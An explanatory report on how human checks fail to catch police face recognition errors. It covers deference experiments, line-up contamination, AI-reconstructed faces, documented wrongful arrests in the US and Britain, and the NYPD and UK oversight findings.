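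Seeing a computer's verdict can make people better at matching faces but still leave them less accurate than the computer alone. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people judged 78 pairs of faces, each shown for between two and ten seconds. After each answer, they saw the verdict of a simulated system, which they knew to be right 92.3% of the time, and could change their minds. Their average accuracy rose from 65% to 79%, but they would have reached 92.3% by accepting every verdict.

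A human check should be most useful on the six pairs that the system got wrong. On these pairs, participants switched from a right answer to the system's wrong one 18% of the time. They switched in 33% of the cases where they had called their first answer a guess, and in 7% of those where they had called it definite.

Hard-to-match faces only partly explain why people miss a computer's mistakes. In *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) made a simulated face recognition system err only on the easiest pairs, which people judged correctly more than 89% of the time without help. Participants still often failed to correct the errors.

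People defer to the software most when they are unsure, so deference would widen its accuracy gaps between groups wherever reviewers find a group's faces hard to judge. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) also found that people deferred more when masks made faces harder to compare.

Police software may also show a candidate's score and criminal record. Stewart and Kukucka gave 149 people two simulated searches, each with a surveillance picture of a real suspect and three lookalikes, none of whom was the suspect. In one search, the lookalikes had scores of 98, 90 and 84, assigned at random. Participants rated the face with the top score as the most similar, but picked each of the three about equally often.

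In the other search, one man had a record of similar crimes, one had been in prison when the crime took place, and one had served in the Coast Guard. The researchers assigned these histories at random too. Of the participants who picked someone, 51% picked the man with the record and 26% picked the man who was in prison at the time, perhaps because they overlooked the dates. In the first search, 74% of participants named an innocent man, and in the second, 57% did.

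The first search used white faces and the second used Black faces, so the experiment can't show whether a criminal record sways people more than a score does. If it does, and if it makes reviewers more likely to pick someone, showing them criminal records would add to the errors against any group that the police arrest disproportionately.

Stewart and Kukucka recommend hiding scores and records until the reviewer has written down a decision, shuffling the candidates, and having a second person repeat the review without knowing the first answer. Good evidence supports keeping judgements separate. *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms* reports that averaging one examiner's rating with the best algorithm's was more accurate than averaging two examiners' ratings.

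Their advice to show candidates one at a time has weaker support. Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, copied the system that Italian police use, which always returns 50 candidates and never reports that there is no match. When the right face was missing from the list, the 180 participants picked fewer wrong people when they saw a screenful of faces at once than when they saw one face at a time. But they had memorised the face beforehand, so the result may not apply to reviewers who keep the probe in view.

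### The race and age of the face

People compare faces of their own race more accurately than other faces. Wang, Laming and Andrews (2022), in *Covariation in the recognition of own-race and other-race faces*, found this even when both pictures were in view. In memory tests, according to *Spotting missing or wanted people*, the difference often takes the form of false alarms, because people confuse faces of another race with one another more easily. Reviewers are there to prevent such false alarms. White super-recognisers do better than average on Black faces but worse than they do on white faces, according to Nautilus' *Human Super-Recognizers See Faces Better Than AI* (2023).

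Whether this widens the software's gaps depends on who reviews the matches. Suppose the software produces 40 false matches for Black people and 10 for white people, and white reviewers accept 15% of the false matches for Black people and 10% of those for white people. Six Black people and one white person are then wrongly identified, so a fourfold gap becomes sixfold. If the reviewers are Black and accept 10% of the false matches for Black people and 15% of those for white people, the figures are 4 and 1.5, and the gap shrinks to less than threefold.

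The real effect may be smaller than in this example. *The Effects of Handedness Consistency* describes the own-race advantage as reliable but small, and Zhou, Burton and Jenkins (2021), in *Two Factors in Face Recognition*, found that being familiar with a face matters several times more than sharing the person's race. Wang and colleagues found that people who were good with faces of their own race tended to be good with those of other races, so choosing reviewers for their skill should help every group.

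Software tends to produce more false positives for teenagers, and human checks may widen this age gap as well. In White and colleagues' 2015 study, when the right person was missing from the list, students wrongly picked somebody more often for adolescents than for adults, although the overall effect of age on this error was borderline.

### How a false match contaminates a line-up

After the review, a detective may show the chosen photograph to a witness. In the United States this usually means a line-up of six photographs, one of the suspect and five of "fillers", people the police know to be innocent. It looks like an independent test of the match, but it can go wrong even if everybody is honest:

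1. The culprit isn't in the gallery, so the search returns a stranger who looks very like the culprit.
2. The detective places the stranger's photograph among five fillers who look less like the culprit.
3. The witness remembers the culprit's face, looks for it in the line-up, and picks the stranger as the closest.
4. The detective now has a computer match and an eyewitness, but both rest on the same resemblance.

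*Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* (2024), by the American Civil Liberties Union, traces several known wrongful arrests to police going straight from a face recognition search to a line-up. Many forces warn officers that a match is only a lead and needs further investigation. A line-up can seem to satisfy that rule, but Detroit's police chief has acknowledged that holding one straight after a search can taint it.

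Argueta and colleagues tested how the size of the gallery affects witnesses. They chose eight Black men from a collection of police photographs as the culprits, and searched for each in galleries of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 pictures of other Black men. The 104 participants, recruited at a university, learned a culprit's face by sorting photographs, took a short break, and then viewed six photographs one at a time. One showed either the culprit or the top match from one of the galleries. The other five were fillers, and each culprit had the same fillers whichever of these faces was shown.

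| Suspect's photograph | Picked the suspect | Picked a filler | Picked nobody | Confidence in a pick (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real culprit | 54.9% | 14.7% | 30.4% | 7.5 |
| Lookalike from 500 | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% | 5.8 |
| Lookalike from 5,000 | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% | 5.4 |
| Lookalike from 24,000 | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% | 6.2 |

The largest gallery more than doubled the share of witnesses who picked the innocent lookalike. Among witnesses who made a wrong choice, 32% picked the lookalike with the largest gallery and 20% with the two smaller ones. Choosing evenly among the six photographs would have given 17%. Witnesses were also more confident in their choices with the largest gallery than with the 5,000-picture one, but not clearly more confident than with the smallest.

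On these figures, a witness's choice can add only a little to the software's match. Witnesses picked the real culprit 2.7 times as often as the lookalike from the largest gallery (54.9 ÷ 20.2). If the software's top match had a 10% chance of being the culprit before the line-up, a witness's choice would raise that to only about 23%. With a lookalike from the smallest gallery, it would rise to about 43%.

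Eight culprits, all from one group, are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely. Police galleries are also far larger. One search that led to a wrongful arrest in Michigan covered about 49 million photographs. Argueta and colleagues expect the effect to be stronger in galleries that large, which seems likely, since a larger gallery contains closer lookalikes. They doubt that an examiner's review would prevent it, because all the top candidates will resemble the culprit.

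Line-ups probably widen the gaps between groups caused by the software's errors, because the software will find closer lookalikes in a group that the police have photographed disproportionately. *Effects of Changes in Background Colour* reviews line-up studies which found that witnesses are also more likely to pick an innocent person of another race. An Indiana law that took effect in 2026 bars police from holding a line-up after a face recognition match unless they have other evidence against the suspect.

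### Poor probes and invented faces

When a face is blurred or partly hidden, the right person's match score falls, the reviewer can no longer see the mole or scar that would rule out a stranger, and an unsure reviewer relies more on the software. People may be tempted to repair the picture with generative AI, which fills in the missing parts with plausible detail.

After a masked immigration agent shot and killed a civilian in Minnesota, people online used the chatbot Grok to remove the mask from an image of the agent, then ran the result through an image search. They wrongly identified the agent as Steve Grove, the publisher of a local newspaper.

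Cooper and Farid (2026), in *AI-POWERED FACIAL MASK REMOVAL IS NOT SUITABLE FOR IDENTIFICATION*, tested how closely AI-reconstructed faces resemble the real person. They removed the lower half of 400 faces, had AI models fill it in, and compared the results with the originals. On their similarity scale, two photographs of the same person scored 0.71 on average, and photographs of two different people of the same sex and race scored 0.04. The reconstructions scored 0.34 for ChatGPT and 0.52 for Gemini. Grok, which they tried on 80 of the faces, scored 0.51. These scores may overstate the resemblance, because the pose and lighting were identical in both pictures.

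Researchers used photographs of 91 US senators wearing masks, had ChatGPT and Gemini remove the masks, and compared the results with the senators' official portraits. At a threshold with a false match rate of 1 in 100, 8% of the unmasked faces failed to match the right senator. At 1 in a million, 52% failed, compared with about 0.005% of ordinary pairs of photographs. The output also changes from one attempt to the next. When ChatGPT unmasked one senator 100 times, the match scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.54.

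Cooper and Farid measured missed matches, but a search without a threshold can easily turn a missed match into a false one. As the right person's score falls, a stranger is more likely to come first, and that stranger will tend to have a mouth and jaw like the ones the AI invented. The reviewer then compares two sharp, complete faces and sees no sign that the AI guessed half of one. Women's reconstructed faces scored lower than men's with both ChatGPT and Gemini, so reconstruction could add to women's higher rate of missed matches.

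### Telling whether the person is in the gallery

Many of these problems begin with a search for somebody who isn't in the gallery. Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025), in *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?*, propose a way to detect such searches when the top candidate has several photographs on file. If the candidate is the person in the probe, the other photographs should also rank near the top. A chance lookalike's other photographs should rank much lower, because the resemblance may come from the lighting, expression or beard in one photograph.

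The researchers ran each search twice, once with the right person's photographs in the gallery and once without. They recorded where the top candidate's three other photographs ranked, and trained a small neural network to use those three ranks to determine whether the right person was in the gallery. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for African American men, using a recent recognition algorithm called AdaFace.

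| Method | Original probe | Blurred | Low resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks of the other photographs | 97.7% | 97.4% | 93.3% |
| Combining the photographs into one score (CAFace) | 87.1% | 92.8% | 93.5% |
| Threshold on the top score | 71.4% | 72.5% | 71.6% |

The threshold was very strict, so a looser one might have done better. Even so, the ranks clearly contain information that a single score lacks. The method depends on a good algorithm, however. With FaceNet, an older one, its answers for low-resolution probes were hardly better than chance.

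Accuracy was similar across groups when the photographs were good, but differed more when they were poor. With one of the newer algorithms, accuracy on low-resolution probe photographs was 95.7% for African American men and 86.2% for white women. The method could therefore narrow the software's racial gaps while protecting women less than men.

Half of the test searches were for people in the gallery, which may not be true of police searches. Suppose only one police search in ten is for someone in the gallery, and the method is right 97.7% of the time whether or not the person is there. In 1,000 searches, it would approve about 98 correct candidates and about 20 wrong ones, so about one in six approved candidates would be the wrong person. Without the method, at least 900 of the 1,000 top candidates would be wrong.

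The main obstacle is that the method needs at least two photographs of each person in the gallery, and the test used four. The police would have enough photographs of someone they have arrested several times, but the method can't protect a person with only one custody picture or driving licence photograph on file.

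## Wrongful arrests in the United States

US police have arrested at least 15 innocent people after a face recognition search returned the wrong person. In the best-documented cases, human review did not prevent the arrest because a witness, a detective or a security contractor looked at the match and accepted it.

### Two arrests in Detroit

In October 2018 a thief took several watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. A dim still from the shop's security video showed a man in a cap who was not looking at the camera. Michigan State Police used software from DataWorks Plus to compare the still with about 49 million photographs, including driving licence pictures. One of the possible matches was an old licence photograph of Robert Williams, a Black man from a Detroit suburb.

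The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* prints the two pictures side by side and notes that it is hard to tell whether they show the same man. Detroit police relied on a security contractor to decide, though the contractor had only watched the video and had not witnessed the theft. The contractor picked Williams from a line-up of six photographs. Nobody asked Williams where he had been that evening.

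Officers arrested Williams outside his home in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours. "My daughters can't unsee me being handcuffed and put into a police car," he said. Prosecutors dropped the case after two weeks. The ACLU sued Detroit on his behalf in 2021, and the city settled, agreeing to new limits on how its police use line-ups.

Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her in February 2023 for a robbery and carjacking. The image used for the search came from a petrol station's video of a woman who had returned the victim's stolen phone. DataWorks Plus software again supplied the match, a 2015 police photograph of Woodruff. The victim picked that photograph from a line-up.

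The Federation of American Scientists points out that Woodruff was pregnant and the suspect in the surveillance footage was not. An officer at the door could have seen the difference by comparing her with the footage. Police held her for 11 hours, and prosecutors dropped the charges the following month.

### Robert Dillon and the 93 percent score

A face recognition search led police to Robert Dillon, a white man now aged 52, when they were looking for a man who had tried to lure a young girl at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. According to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*, the search used grainy surveillance stills. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran it with FACES, a system that the sheriff of Pinellas County operates with algorithms from Idemia. FACES returned Dillon with a similarity score of 93 percent.

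A restaurant employee then picked Dillon's photograph from a line-up and told police that he was a regular customer. Police should have doubted this, because Dillon lived in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away. He says he has never been to Jacksonville Beach, and a search of licence plate scans found no record of his car near the restaurant.

Police arrested Dillon in August 2024, months after the incident. He had to post bond and hire a lawyer. Prosecutors cleared him after he sent them text messages showing that he was at work as usual on the day of the crime. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports that in June 2026 he joined an ACLU lawsuit against the Jacksonville Beach police and others.

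A similarity score of 93 percent does not mean there was a 93% chance that police had the right man. To work out that probability, an investigator would need to know how often strangers score that high and how many strangers the software searched. Suppose that one stranger in a million would score 93 or more against this probe image, and that the gallery holds 10 million people. About ten strangers would then reach 93. If the culprit is also in the gallery and scores at least 93, each of the 11 people at that level has about a 9% chance of being the culprit. If there is only an even chance that the culprit is in the gallery, the figure drops to about 5%.

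A score of 93 could be strong evidence if the gallery were smaller, or if the algorithm almost never gave strangers such a high score. A detective can't tell from the score alone whether either condition holds. The probability that the match is correct also isn't the probability of guilt, because a correct match would only have put Dillon in the restaurant. Other evidence matters too, and one of those 11 people who lives 300 miles away is much less likely to be the culprit than somebody who lives nearby.

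### Two women jailed for bank frauds in distant states

Angela Lipps, a white grandmother in Tennessee, went to jail for a fraud committed in North Dakota, more than 1,200 miles from her home. Underhill (2026), in *AI Facial Recognition Error Jails Tennessee Grandmother for Months*, reports that police in Fargo were investigating a woman who had used a fake US Army identity card to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from banks in April and May 2025. The probe images came from surveillance footage. Underhill does not name the software or the database, and describes the result only as a potential match.

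Fargo detectives checked the face recognition match themselves and concluded that Lipps resembled the woman in the footage in face, body type and hairstyle. However, hairstyle is easy to change and many women share a body type. The detectives obtained a warrant even though Lipps had no known ties to North Dakota.

US Marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was looking after four children. A Tennessee jail held her without bail until late October, and she first appeared in a Fargo courtroom 108 days after her arrest. She went free after nearly six months in jail, having proved that she was not in North Dakota at the time of the crimes. She could not pay her bills from jail and lost her home, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

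Kimberlee Williams, a white grandmother in Oklahoma, had a similar experience four years earlier. Yu and Wessler, who work for the ACLU, write that someone impersonated customers at bank branches in three Maryland counties in December 2019 and January 2020 and withdrew thousands of dollars. A bank investigator sent a security camera picture to Crimedex, a national email list of police and private investigators. A recipient ran it through face recognition software and replied with Williams's name and photograph.

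The investigator told police in one county that face recognition had produced the name, but not who had run the search or how. Police in the other two counties learned only that someone had "recognized" the suspect as Williams, which made the result of an unknown person's search look like an identification by a witness.

Detectives compared the photographs, thought the two women looked similar, and did not check whether Williams had been in Maryland, though her social media posts had location tags from Oklahoma. One of the frauds involved a cheque made out to a name unconnected with the bank accounts, and nobody investigated that name. The Maryland police did not tell the court about the face recognition search when they applied for a warrant, so the judge had no reason to ask how reliable the search was.

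Security staff at a military base in Oklahoma found the warrants in June 2021, when Williams was accompanying her daughter on a food delivery. She spent six months in jails in Oklahoma and Maryland. After prosecutors dropped the last charges, the authorities released her in December, halfway across the country from her home, with no phone or money.

### Trevis Williams in New York

In the case of Trevis Williams, which concerned an act of public lewdness in Manhattan, the New York City Police Department (NYPD) followed its usual procedure of a face recognition search and then a line-up. The approved database holds arrest and parole photographs, according to the Amsterdam News (2025), and officers need permission from senior officials to search beyond it. After the search returned Williams as a possible match, police put his photograph in an array and the witness picked it.

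The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* gives Williams's height as 6 feet 2 inches (188 cm) and the suspect's as 5 feet 6 inches (168 cm). Yu and Wessler add that Williams was 70 pounds (32 kg) heavier than the suspect. A face search does not measure height, but detectives could have compared Williams's height with the suspect's description before putting Williams in the line-up.

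Police arrested Williams, who is 36, in April 2025 and held him for two days on a charge of indecent exposure. His lawyer, Diane Akerman of the Legal Aid Society, said that prosecutors continued the case even after the defence gave them evidence that he had been nowhere near the scene. Until the court dismissed the case, he risked having to register as a sex offender.

### The other known cases

Yu and Wessler name eight more people. They give places and dates but no ages, and do not give everyone's race. The table adds race where it is widely reported, and includes a more recent case from Jacksonville.

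| Person | Arrest | Police | Sex, race and age | Details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | February 2019 | Woodbridge, New Jersey | Black man | Police did not wait for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else |
| Michael Oliver | July 2019 | Detroit, Michigan | Black man | Had full tattoo sleeves, unlike the suspect |
| Christopher Gatlin | August 2021 | St. Louis, Missouri | Black man | Jailed for 17 months over an assault |
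| Alonzo Sawyer | March 2022 | Maryland transit police | Black man | – |
| Randal Quran Reid | November 2022 | Georgia police, on a Louisiana warrant | Black man | Police apparently did not check whether he had been in Louisiana |
| Jason Killinger | September 2023 | Reno, Nevada | Man | – |
| Javier Lorenzano-Nunez | October 2024 | Phoenix, Arizona | Man | – |
| Beau Burgess | August 2025 | Orlando, Florida | Man | – |
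| "Nick" | – | Jacksonville, Florida | Man, 38 | Lost $45,000, and a court separated him from his daughter |

Gatlin's detention is the longest known. The probe image in his case showed a man in a hood with part of his face hidden, and the Federation of American Scientists says nobody could expect a reliable identification from it. Clearing his name took two years. The Federation dates the arrest to 2020, while Yu and Wessler date it to 2021.

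### Counting the arrests

Counts published in 2026 range from nine to 15 wrongful arrests. The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine as of March. Yu and Wessler later counted 14, including the arrest of Kimberlee Williams. All 14 took place by August 2025, so the count of nine had missed some earlier cases.

In June, CBS News wrote of "over a dozen" cases, which agrees with the ACLU's list of 14. Biometric Update called Dillon the fifteenth person, but the ACLU's list already included him. The publication may have counted him twice or known of a case that the ACLU had left out.

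More reports from Jacksonville followed later in 2026. In June, Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case* (2026) reported that a North Carolina man had spent more than 50 days in jail for a Jacksonville crime he did not commit. In September, Payne's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) reported that the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office had wrongly pursued "Nick". A judge had ordered the authorities to expunge his case, but a police report survived. The two stories may be about the same man, so they bring the ACLU's total to 15 or 16.

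The Legal Aid Society has seen seven wrongful arrests involving face recognition in New York in five years, but Trevis Williams is the only New Yorker on the ACLU's list. If the other six meet the same definition, the national total is 21 or 22.

The true number is probably well above that. Kimberlee Williams's arrest took almost five years to become publicly known as a face recognition case, and the Maryland police had kept the search from the court. Defendants who never learn of a search cannot blame it for their arrest. Some innocent people may also have pleaded guilty to get out of jail, and nobody would count their arrests as wrongful.

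### What the cases say about race and sex

Most of the people known to have been wrongly arrested are Black. The first six cases to become public all involved Black people, which seemed to confirm NIST's test results. Later cases are more mixed. At least eight of the 14 people on the ACLU's list are Black, and at least three are white.

The share of face recognition searches that are for Black suspects determines whether eight Black victims out of 14 is surprisingly many. If the software and the officers were equally reliable for everyone, and half of all searches were for Black suspects, eight or more of the 14 victims would be Black by chance about 40% of the time. If a quarter of searches were for Black suspects, this would happen only about 1% of the time. Nobody has published the national share, and it must vary greatly from place to place. Three of the 14 arrests were in Detroit, where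 more than three-quarters of residents are Black.

Arrest patterns also affect who is in the gallery, which compounds any imbalance in the searches. Most algorithms produce more false positives for women than for men, yet 11 of the 14 people on the list are men, most likely because police search for far more men. Police search patterns could affect the racial figures just as strongly, in either direction.

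Nearly all the known cases became public because someone found a lawyer or reporter willing to take an interest. Lawyers worried about racial bias may have looked hardest for Black clients, while people without money or support may never have found a lawyer. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

The arrests therefore can't measure how biased the software is. NIST's tests do that much better, because they include hundreds of thousands of searches with known answers. The arrests do show that a false match can get past every later check and put an innocent person in jail, sometimes for months.

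### How many searches police run

The number of wrongful arrests, whether 15 or 22, can't be converted into a rate per search because there is no national total of police searches. About 10% of US police departments use face recognition, according to the Federation of American Scientists. FACES alone served 263 local departments in mid-2022, and Biometric Update, citing *Wired*, reports that nobody audits the system for misuse. Police logs would also miss searches like the one that implicated Kimberlee Williams, which an unidentified member of an email list ran.

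New York has released more data on police face recognition than most places. *Biometrics* (2026), published by CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software, cites a figure of about 26,000 searches in 2025 by the NYPD's Facial Identification Section, which normally handles them. The Federation of American Scientists reports 2,878 arrests resulting from face recognition in the department's first five years of using it. If arrests have continued at that pace, the seven wrongful arrests the Legal Aid Society has seen amount to about one in 400. That is a minimum, because the society sees only some defendants and lawyers cannot always find out that police used the software.

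Earlier counts of the NYPD's face recognition searches did not include all of them. In 2021 Biometric Update reported a BuzzFeed News finding that NYPD officers had run 11,000 searches with Clearview AI, a company whose gallery comes from pictures on the internet. Department policy allowed only a specialist team to use face recognition, but many of the officers using the app were not on that team. Officials had previously denied any relationship with the company.

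The NYPD may not know how often its face recognition matches are wrong. Amnesty International's *USA* (2025) describes how Amnesty and the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York privacy group, obtained thousands of police records after a five-year lawsuit. According to CounterVortex's *NYPD documents reveal 'surveillance abuses'*, those records show that the department stopped tracking accuracy in 2015 because the error rates were too high, but kept using the technology. It spent more than $5 million on face recognition between 2019 and 2020.

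### The New York audit

The official audit is by the Inspector General for the NYPD, whose office is part of the city's Department of Investigation, and the department published it on 17 November 2026. The Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act, a 2020 city law, requires the police to publish a policy for each surveillance technology, and the Inspector General checks whether they comply.

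The Chief reports that the police largely complied with the law, but the audit found gaps in training, oversight and record keeping for face recognition. The most serious gap was in the human review of matches. NYPD rules require a second team member to review a match and a supervisor to approve it before it goes to detectives, but CaraComp reports that about a third of the Intelligence Division's searches went ahead without the supervisor's review.

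The 26,000 searches belong to the Facial Identification Section, while the missing reviews were in the Intelligence Division, so the figures do not show that a third of those searches skipped this step. A match that missed review was not necessarily wrong, but one fewer person had a chance to notice if it was.

The Legal Aid Society had already complained about the Intelligence Division in August 2025. *Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies* (2025), its letter to the Inspector General, described Trevis Williams's arrest and asked for an investigation. In a press release, the Legal Aid Society (2025) alleged that a unit within the division had produced matches after the main unit had failed to find any, and had not kept proper records. If that is true, the searches were particularly risky. When the specialists find no match, the person may not be in the gallery, and searching again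 with looser settings or a different database is more likely to return a lookalike.

The audit also covers searches of photographs from outside the department. CaraComp mentions nearly 100 approved requests in which another NYPD unit asked US Customs and Border Protection to search external photo collections. Such searches can include people whom the New York police have never arrested.

An earlier audit, the NYC Department of Investigation's *An Assessment of NYPD's Response to the POST Act* (2022), also found that the police had largely complied. But the Department of Investigation asked for clearer information about which technologies the police used and how, according to Biometric Update's *NYPD uses obtuse language to avoid revealing what surveillance, biometrics it deploys*. A police department can evidently meet most of the law's requirements, which mainly concern publishing policies,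 while officers skip a check that one of those policies requires.

Nadia Shihata, the city's investigation commissioner, said the police could strengthen transparency and control. The NYPD said it was reviewing the report. The Legal Aid Society said the findings confirmed its concerns.

### Dividing the blame

Without the software, detectives in Fargo would have had no reason to consider Angela Lipps. The same is true of Kimberlee Williams and Dillon, who lived far from the crimes and had no known connection with them. In a conventional investigation, police can also accuse the wrong person, but they usually start with people who live nearby, knew the victim or have committed similar crimes, whereas a face recognition search can pick out anyone from millions of photographs.

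When the culprit is missing from the gallery, a search without a threshold always returns a wrong name, even if the software is working properly. Better algorithms would prevent some of these arrests, mainly those where the culprit was in the gallery but the software ranked someone else higher. Accounts of these cases seldom establish whether that happened.

Investigators had other ways to prevent the arrests, and most required little effort. They could have asked the suspect's employer about one working day, compared two heights, looked for tattoos, or waited for a fingerprint result. In *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*, Biometric Update concludes that "the tools will fail if the police do". McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, makes the same criticism of the Jacksonville police,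 who treated candidate matches as probable cause, the legal grounds for an arrest, instead of as leads to investigate. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that misuse of the results can matter more than technical error.

Yu and Wessler reply that the two kinds of failure are hard to separate, because a computer's match persuades officers and witnesses that they have found the culprit. They trace at least seven of the wrongful arrests to line-ups tainted in this way. The experiments on deference to a computer's verdict support their argument. Police departments have also warned officers for years that a match is only a lead, but the arrests have continued. If detectives predictably trust the software too much, their excessive trust should be counted among the risks of using it.

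*Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) sets out the position of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that the technology is too dangerous for police to use even if it is fully accurate. This argument concerns surveillance and police power, and the wrongful arrests neither prove nor refute it. A fully accurate system that could also recognise when the culprit was not in the gallery would have prevented all of these arrests.

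Police leaders have mostly blamed the investigations rather than the software. After Woodruff's case became public, Detroit's police chief, James White, attributed it to poor investigative work. His predecessor, James Craig, had admitted in 2020 that the software would misidentify people about 96% of the time if officers used it alone. Craig was arguing for human checks, but at that error rate the people doing the checking would have to reject most of the software's matches.

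An NYPD spokesperson told the Amsterdam News that face recognition was an "important tool" and that officers "cannot and will never make an arrest solely using" it. The NYPD's published policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026), likewise provides that a match does not by itself establish probable cause. But police could say the same about all six cases detailed above, because each also involved either a line-up or an officer's opinion that two faces looked alike. This additional evidence was weak because it depended on the same resemblance that had produced the match. A rule requiring evidence unrelated to the person's face, such as a phone record or a fingerprint, would have been much harder to satisfy in these cases.

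Dillon's case suggests that small differences between groups are not enough to prevent wrongful arrests. The industry defends face recognition by saying that the best algorithms now have very small differences, and Biometric Update makes the same point. The search that led to Dillon used algorithms from Idemia, whose recent products have some of the smallest gaps in NIST's tests, though the Florida system may have run an older version. Dillon is also a white man, and white men had among the lowest false match rates in those tests. He still went to jail because his face was similar to the one in a grainy picture and nobody checked where he had been.

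## Police face recognition in Britain and Western Australia

In January 2026 two Hampshire police officers arrested Alvi Choudhury at his door in Southampton for a burglary in Milton Keynes, more than 100 miles away. Choudhury, a 26-year-old British Asian software engineer, had never been to Milton Keynes and had been working at the time of the burglary. Wilding (2026), in *The rise of facial recognition policing*, reports that Choudhury waited 10 hours in a cell for officers from Thames Valley Police to question him. They showed him a picture of the suspect, another South Asian man. He asked whether it looked anything like him, and the officers laughed. They released him at about 2 am.

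Choudhury learned a week later, after he complained, that a face recognition search had produced his name. The police had a photograph of him from 2021, when officers arrested him by mistake after someone attacked him on a night out. They released him without charge but kept the picture. His solicitor, Iain Gould, writes in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* that Choudhury had no convictions and that the photograph was more than four years old at the time of the burglary. Gould believes the reviewing officers saw a broad racial likeness and overlooked the differences between the two men.

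Thames Valley Police told Choudhury that bias in the software may have led to his arrest, but denied racial profiling on the grounds that officers had compared the pictures themselves beforehand. That comparison was the safeguard against the software's mistakes, so the force's defence implies that the safeguard failed too.

One arrest can't show that bias was the cause, because the software sometimes misidentifies white men too. But Choudhury belongs to two groups, Asian men and people in their twenties, that had high false positive rates in the National Physical Laboratory's test of the Cognitec software.

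The software contributed less to another wrongful arrest in Britain. According to Wilding, South Wales Police paid damages in November 2025 to a Black man whom officers had wrongly arrested over stalking offences. Somebody had chosen him from the software's candidate list, although it ranked him only 32nd for similarity to the suspect.

Wilding and Boffey cite documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates British forces. According to these documents, no force had reported a wrongful arrest from a search of the national database by November 2025. The South Wales case is consistent with this if officers searched the force's own photographs instead. Two other solicitors told Wilding they were working on further claims of wrongful arrest.

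### What the police knew, and when

British police have been able to search the Police National Database by face since 2014. They ran 3,360 searches that year, nearly 20,000 in 2021, when the Home Office updated the algorithm, and 85,000 in 2022. Home Office tests in 2022 found that the new version returned seven times as many correct matches, but it produced more false positives for women than for men and its performance varied by race.

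The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) then measured the bias in detail. *Police* (Jones, 2026), a written answer to Parliament by the policing minister, Sarah Jones, gives the official dates. Wilding and Boffey obtained the police account from the NPCC's documents.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | NPL gives the Home Office draft findings of possible bias |
| September 2024 | Police chiefs learn of the bias, and the NPCC orders a higher threshold |
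| October 2024 | The NPCC reverses the order, and Home Office ministers first learn of the bias |
| April 2025 | NPL delivers its final report |
| Late November 2025 | The data regulator learns of the bias |
| 5 December 2025 | The public learns of it, when the Home Office publishes the findings |

The Home Office therefore knew of a possible problem for about 21 months before the public did. The data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had only a week's notice. The ICO's deputy commissioner called the delay disappointing, given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and the police, in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Gould quotes the association of police and crime commissioners, who oversee forces locally, as saying that the lack of evidence of harm to any individual was "more by luck than design".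 Hampshire police arrested Choudhury the following month.

### Why forces wanted the lower threshold back

The higher threshold cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that is a fall from 14,000 searches with a possible match to 3,500. The NPCC acknowledged in its documents that the change greatly reduced bias by race, age and sex. But forces complained that a once effective tactic now produced little, and the NPCC restored the old threshold within weeks.

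Whether the forces were right depends on how many of the lost results were correct, which those percentages don't measure. In NPL's test, raising Cognitec's threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 increased missed matches only from 1% to 8%. If police pictures were as good as NPL's, the higher threshold would have removed far fewer than three-quarters of the correct results, so most of the lost results must have been wrong. If police pictures were much worse, many genuine matches would have scored too low, and the forces would have lost real leads. The higher threshold probably removed both wrong results and real leads. The police could find out how many of each by checking how the cases ended for a sample of the lost results.

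Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that the episode raises the question of whether the tool is useful only to people who accept its biases. The Home Office and the NPCC refused to say what the threshold is now. In a second written answer, *Police* (Jones, 2026), the minister said that one chief constable sets the threshold for every force, weighing fairness against the need to find true matches, and that the Home Office gives no guidance on it.

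More recent figures suggest that the setting is still loose. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) reports 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% of them returned at least one possible match. That is well above the 56% that forces fought to restore, although the two figures may not cover the same searches.

### The police inspectorate's findings

When the Home Office published NPL's results, it asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine retrospective face recognition. Jones told Parliament that the inspectors would consider whether it had caused wrongful arrests, or was likely to have done so. They reported on 11 November 2026.

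Some investigators did not know that a match is a lead to follow up (intelligence) rather than evidence. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, adds that some acted on possible matches without making enough other enquiries. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a result and took inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that users had searched with blurred pictures and pictures containing several faces, and that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted.

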